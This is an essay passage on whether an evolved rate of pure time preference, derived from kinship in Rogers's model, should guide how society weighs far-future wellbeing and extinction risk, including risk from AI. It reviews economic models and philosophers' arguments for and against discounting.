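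Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, use population growth and mortality but not relatedness, although they credit Rogers among others with identifying this origin of time preference. They note that mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than those observed in humans and animals. They explain this partly by suggesting that people may choose smaller, earlier rewards because they expect a later reward to lose value or are too poor to wait for it, and so appear impatient even if their underlying discount rate is low.

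### How 2 percent compares with observed rates

In experiments, people discount much faster than 2 percent a year. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis by Matousek and colleagues in which the average rate was about 33 percent. At that rate, a benefit ten years away keeps about 4 percent of its value, compared with 82 percent at 2 percent. The estimates are very uncertain and vary with context, and people tend to be less patient about health than about money.

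These experiments do not test Rogers's long-run rate directly, because it applies to delays of more than 50 years, but his rates for short delays are also far below the experimental average.

Studies of actual saving give lower discount rates than experiments do. Bozio, Laroque and O'Dea (2016), in *Discount rate heterogeneity among older households*, used data on older households' income and wealth to work out their consumption over time, and inferred a much lower average rate. According to Growiec and Prettner, models of whole economies typically use discount rates of around 5 percent.

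Real interest rates are a more natural comparison, since Rogers set out to predict them. But there is no single real interest rate. Government bonds usually return less than shares, and returns on both have varied greatly over time, so it is easy to find some rate close to 2 percent.

A close match would also be hard to explain in a growing economy. Rogers assumes that a daughter will be no richer than her mother. Dropping that assumption and adding the growth term from the Ramsey formula gives

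i = (ln 2)/T + ρ + η × (yearly growth of consumption per person)

With growth of 2 percent, the predicted interest rate rises from 2.4 percent to 4.4 percent if η is 1, and to 6.4 percent if η is 2. An observed rate of 2 percent in such an economy would therefore count against the model. Rogers could avoid this only by setting η to zero, but that would contradict his derivation by implying that an extra meal does as much good for a rich person as for a poor one.

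Even an interest rate that matched the corrected prediction would not show that relatedness was the cause. A death rate of 2.4 percent a year would add as much to the interest rate as the halving per generation in Rogers's model. With growth of 2 percent and an η of 1, the Ramsey formula also gives an interest rate of 2 percent for people who have no pure time preference.

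## What an evolved discount rate implies for the far future and AI catastrophe

Suppose a government adopted Rogers's long-run prediction as its rate of pure time preference, and halved the weight it gave to people's wellbeing for every 28.9 years into the future. Wellbeing a century from now would keep 9 percent of its weight, and wellbeing a thousand years from now about 4 parts in 100 billion. If humanity continued forever at its present size and standard of living, its entire future would be worth about 42 years of present wellbeing. Everything after the first century would account for less than four of those years.

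The same rate makes little difference over a few years. A catastrophe three years away keeps 93 percent of its weight, so people who fear that AI could soon kill everyone have almost as much reason to prevent it for their own sake as they would without discounting. The rate mainly affects how much it matters that later generations would never exist. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, lowering the chance of imminent extinction by one percentage point is worth 10,000 years of present wellbeing without discounting, but only five months at Rogers's rate.

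Beard and Kaczmarek argue in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that pure time preference only slightly weakens the case for preventing extinction. That is hard to reconcile with a fall from 10,000 years to five months of wellbeing for everyone alive, although five months is still a great deal. They argue more convincingly that discounting greatly reduces the value of making life slightly better in 100,000 years, so ensuring that humanity has a future becomes more important relative to perfecting it.

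### From evolved preferences to public policy

An argument that society should use Rogers's rate because natural selection favoured it needs at least four premises:

- Natural selection favoured halving the value of a benefit for each generation of delay. Robson and Szentes's 2008 comment shows that this does not follow from relatedness alone.
- People still have the preferences that selection favoured. Observed discount rates vary too much to confirm this.
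- Those preferences apply to the choices that governments face. Rogers's mother compares her own consumption with her daughter's, while a government compares whole populations, most of them strangers to any given citizen.
- Governments ought to weigh the future in the same way. This is a moral claim, so biological evidence cannot establish it.

One democratic defence of the moral claim is that a government seems paternalistic if it overrules citizens who care less about the distant future. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, replies that whether a government should override the majority is a separate question from whether the majority is right. A majority might want to wage an aggressive war and care nothing about the foreigners it killed, but that would not justify its indifference. People who do not yet exist cannot vote either, so the present majority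 excludes those with most at stake.

Following people's preferences would not lead to Rogers's rate anyway. The philosopher Harry Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, discusses a 2003 survey in which Shane Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to be as good as saving 100 lives now. The median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2 percent a year. At Rogers's rate, the answer would be 1,100. On another question, 64 percent of respondents judged a death from pollution a century from now to be as bad as one next year. Frederick warned that asking people to choose between present and future lives may suggest to them that future lives should count for less.

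### Partiality to kin

A different defence starts from people's special concern for their families. Philosophers who reject pure time preference usually argue that a person's date of birth cannot make her matter less. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, replies that he cares more about his wife than about strangers without thinking that she has a higher moral status. In the same way, people may care more about their children than about their grandchildren, and more about grandchildren than about remote descendants.

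This resembles Rogers's model, but Mogensen's "discounting for kinship" does not depend on genes. Kinship here means any family relationship that gives people a reason to favour one another. The extra concern for kin is added to the concern people owe any stranger, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. Parfit likewise thought that a discount for kinship should level off, since it is hard to see why effects on the fifteenth generation should concern us more than effects on the sixteenth.

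At a discount rate of 1.5 percent, one person alive now would count for as much as 1,710 descendants living 500 years from now. Mogensen argues that this is acceptable only if people may also put one of their own ahead of 1,710 living strangers, which he considers excessive. He suggests that a future person's weight should never fall below 1/500 of a present person's. Under Rogers's model, the weight halves each generation and falls below that floor after nine generations, or about 260 years. With the floor, another million years of human life at the present level would be worth about 2,000 years of present wellbeing, compared with 42 years if the halving continued.

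Kinship gives people no reason to favour one stranger over another. A citizen of a rich country may have to choose between helping poor people abroad today and protecting their descendants from climate change, and she may be related to neither group. Mogensen responds by considering everyone alive as a group. Suppose Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger are drowning, and the two women can save only two of them, and only by working together. Hiroko has no reason of her own to prefer Nadezhda's daughter to the stranger, but together the women have most reason to save their own two children. The next generation is made up of humanity's children, so humanity as a whole may have a similar reason to favour it over later generations.

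Mogensen proposes taking this perspective on problems that need international cooperation, including risks from AI. He leaves open who belongs to the group and how the reasons of individual parents become reasons for humanity. Until someone answers those questions, the drowning example is suggestive but does not establish a discount rate for governments.

Parfit also denied that kinship matters when people inflict grave harms. He argued that if nuclear tests would kill several people, the American government should not move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the victims are foreigners. Mogensen disagrees, because diverting a runaway trolley seems much worse if it will kill one's own child. If Parfit is right, the developers of a dangerous AI system cannot use kinship to justify discounting the deaths the system might cause later.

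### The case for impartiality

Frank Ramsey, whose formula economists use for social discount rates, called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Most philosophers who have written on the subject agree, including John Rawls, a leading critic of Ramsey's utilitarian tradition. But Beard and Kaczmarek quote another passage in which Ramsey admits that he sees time in perspective, and says of the eventual death of everything that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing".

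Parfit accepts that distance in time often correlates with things that matter, such as uncertainty, greater wealth and weaker family ties. But he thinks policymakers should count each of these separately, because the correlation is rough. Distance in space also correlates with weaker ties, and nobody proposes to discount people's wellbeing according to how far away they live. At Rogers's rate, a radiation leak that killed one person next year would count as worse than one that killed 14,000 people 400 years from now, even if both outcomes were certain.

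Lloyd is one of the few philosophers who think nearness in time always strengthens the duty to save someone. He imagines a woman in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other 6,000 people in seventy years. Many people he has asked would save the 5,000. But Lloyd also thinks discounting is plausible only if the weight of future people levels off above zero. He and Mogensen both defend favouring people closer in time, but neither supports a rate that keeps halving the weight of future people forever.

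### Private and public rates

Some evolutionary models also predict different rates for private and public decisions. *A biological theory of social discounting* (Robson and Szentes 2014) models a population in which each generation leaves both private savings and public capital to the next. Competition between individuals shapes private saving, while competition between groups shapes public saving. At equilibrium, private capital must return at least 2 to 3 percentage points a year more than public capital. If parents required 2.4 percent on their own savings, as Rogers predicts, the group would accept a return of roughly zero on public projects. The result depends on group selection, and biologists disagree about how much it influenced human evolution.

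Sozou reaches a similar conclusion from kinship among neighbours. In his model, an individual discounts benefits to itself at its own death rate plus the chance that a disaster destroys its community. Benefits to the community can outlast the individual, and lose value only through such disasters and as unrelated newcomers gradually replace the individual's kin. If 2 percent of members die each year, newcomers fill a tenth of the vacancies, and disaster strikes with a probability of 0.1 percent a year, the individual discounts its own benefits at 2.1 percent a year but benefits to its community at only 0.3 percent.

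Neither model shows what governments should do, but anyone basing public policy on evolved preferences would have to explain why the private rate is the right one.

### Does the halving apply to extinction?

Rogers's calculation compares a mother with one daughter, but extinction affects all her descendants at once. In a population of constant size, a woman can expect two children who reach adulthood, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren. Their relatedness to her halves each generation while their number doubles, so the total stays the same:

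2 × 1/2 = 4 × 1/4 = 8 × 1/8 = 1

On this count, extinction ten generations from now would destroy as many copies of her genes as extinction in her children's generation. The halving would apply to a store of grain, which only a few descendants can eat, but not to the survival of the species. This is an inference from Rogers's model, not one of his results. It also leaves out shared ancestry. After 33 doublings, she would have more descendants than there are people alive today, so the count must include many people more than once because they descend from her along several lines.

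It does not follow that people evolved to care about extinction without discounting it. Extinction would eliminate all gene variants alike, so preventing it gives no variant an advantage. Suppose a mutation led its carriers to give up a tenth of their food to prevent an asteroid strike. If they succeeded, people without the mutation would survive too and have more to eat, so the mutation would become rarer even though it had saved the species.

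Selection within a population therefore cannot adjust preferences about the extinction of that population. This is also an inference from the model. Selection between groups could favour caution if reckless groups died out while careful ones survived, but that caution would be a response to local disasters, not to the end of humanity.

### Caring only about people close to you

A person who doesn't discount the future might still care little about AI catastrophe because she cares mainly about her family and friends. Suppose the death of everyone alive would be as bad for her as losing 100 close relatives. A 0.01 percent chance of extinction over the next 20 years would then be as bad for her as a 1 percent chance of losing one close relative, which may worry her less than the risks of driving.

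The rest of the world matters even less if people are weighted by their genetic relatedness. If every couple has two children, a person has one sibling, four first cousins and sixteen second cousins, with a relatedness of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/32 respectively. The total relatedness of each group is therefore 1/2, the same as one sibling. About 17 such groups would include eight billion people, so everyone alive together counts as much as about 17 siblings.

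This is a poor guide even to genetic self-interest, because extinction would also end a person's own line of descent and leave no relatives to continue it. Evolution shaped people's emotions, but that doesn't mean people aim to maximize copies of their genes. The argument for indifference also depends heavily on the probability of extinction. At 10 percent, the expected loss is equivalent to ten close relatives.

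Common practical reasons for discounting do not apply to extinction either. The distant future is usually hard to predict, later generations can often deal with a problem themselves, and they will probably be richer. But we can easily predict that extinction would be permanent, and it would leave nobody to solve the problem or enjoy the wealth.

### Does acknowledging the danger discourage prevention?

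Growiec and Prettner argue that greater awareness of extinction risk could make people less willing to prevent extinction. In their model, all humans die in a given year with probability M, the extinction hazard. If humanity survives, each individual dies with probability m. A selfish individual multiplies the value of next year's wellbeing by (1 − M)(1 − m) and does not care whether she dies alone or with everyone else.

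Someone who cares equally about all members of her dynasty also counts births, at rate b, which gives a factor of (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b). In a population of constant size, births cancel out individual deaths, leaving only 1 − M. For Growiec and Prettner's "selfish gene", a birth only partly replaces a death, so they raise (1 + b) to a power α less than one. The table shows the resulting discount rates when m is 2 percent and α is one half.

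| Perspective | Discount factor in a constant population | Yearly rate if M is zero | Yearly rate if M is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | (1 − M)(1 − m) | 2% | 3% |
| Dynasty | 1 − M | 0% | 1% |
| "Selfish gene" | (1 − M)(1 − m)^(1−α) | 1% | 2% |

The "selfish gene" case doesn't account for every child having two parents. A child carries half of her mother's genome and half of her father's, so a couple who have two children and then die leave as many gene copies as they had. In a constant population, α should therefore be almost exactly one, reduced only by mutation. The gene's discount factor is then 1 − M, the same as the dynasty's, which agrees with the count of descendants above.

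The main argument does not depend on the gene case, because a higher M means a higher discount rate from every perspective. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe that AI could cause extinction will become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. They make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI capabilities. People can support such a measure and lower their estimate of M.

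That exception covers most of the decisions that matter, because few people would pay for a safety measure they did not expect to work. To avoid the paradox in a policy analysis, Beard and Kaczmarek recommend that the discount rate include only the background risk that a decision leaves unchanged. Any risk that the decision would change belongs among its costs and benefits.

The paradox has some force if a high risk will persist. If the risk of extinction is 1 percent a year, humanity can expect to survive for about 100 years, and permanently halving the risk adds another 100. If the risk is 0.1 percent a year, halving it adds 1,000 years. People in greater danger gain less from the same proportional reduction because they will probably still die out fairly soon.

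A temporary danger strengthens the case for prevention. Suppose AI creates a 10 percent chance of extinction during a short transition, after which humanity is safe. Removing that danger is worth ten times as much as removing a 1 percent danger. Whether fear of AI weakens the case for prevention therefore depends largely on whether people expect the danger to pass.

### Will competition favour longer views?

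The economist Robin Hanson has used the halving argument to explain why people neglect the distant future. In his blog post *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, he notes that investment returns have long exceeded economic growth, so a patient organization could buy future influence cheaply. At 3 percent a year, savings grow 19-fold in a century, yet few families, firms or nations save this way.

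One explanation Hanson considers is that genes still control how far ahead people plan, even though culture changes much faster. Another is that people are so bad at making and carrying out long-term plans that cultures learned not to trust them. He leans towards a compromise in which cultures have learned to take a long view in a few areas, such as spreading a religion, but have not yet found a general method. He thinks a factor of two per generation is a fair approximation to actual financial returns. He offers this halving per generation as a possible cause and does not test it against the alternatives.

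A reader's comment on the post objects that ageing explains most discounting. A mother has a reason to save for her daughter instead of her future self because the mother will be old by then. In Rogers's model too, a mother who did not age would prefer to save for herself, since her relatedness to herself is one, and the halving would disappear.

In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson predicts that our descendants will take much longer views and pay more attention to long-run competition. He had already given a reason in *Evolved Preferences* (1997), where he credits the halving to Hansson and Stuart, although the results he describes are Rogers's. He cites a model by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley in which selection among investors favours those with the most patience and the most accurate beliefs. He argues that the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction should prevail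 as people find ways to pass on information without sexual reproduction.

Rogers's formula supports part of this prediction, because the halving disappears for an agent that reproduces by making exact copies of itself. But Robson and colleagues found that sexual reproduction can make parents more patient, which undermines the general contrast between copying and sexual reproduction. Rogers's formula also adds the population growth rate to the discount rate. Software agents that doubled in number every year would have a discount rate of 69 percent, and they would become more patient than humans only after their growth had slowed.
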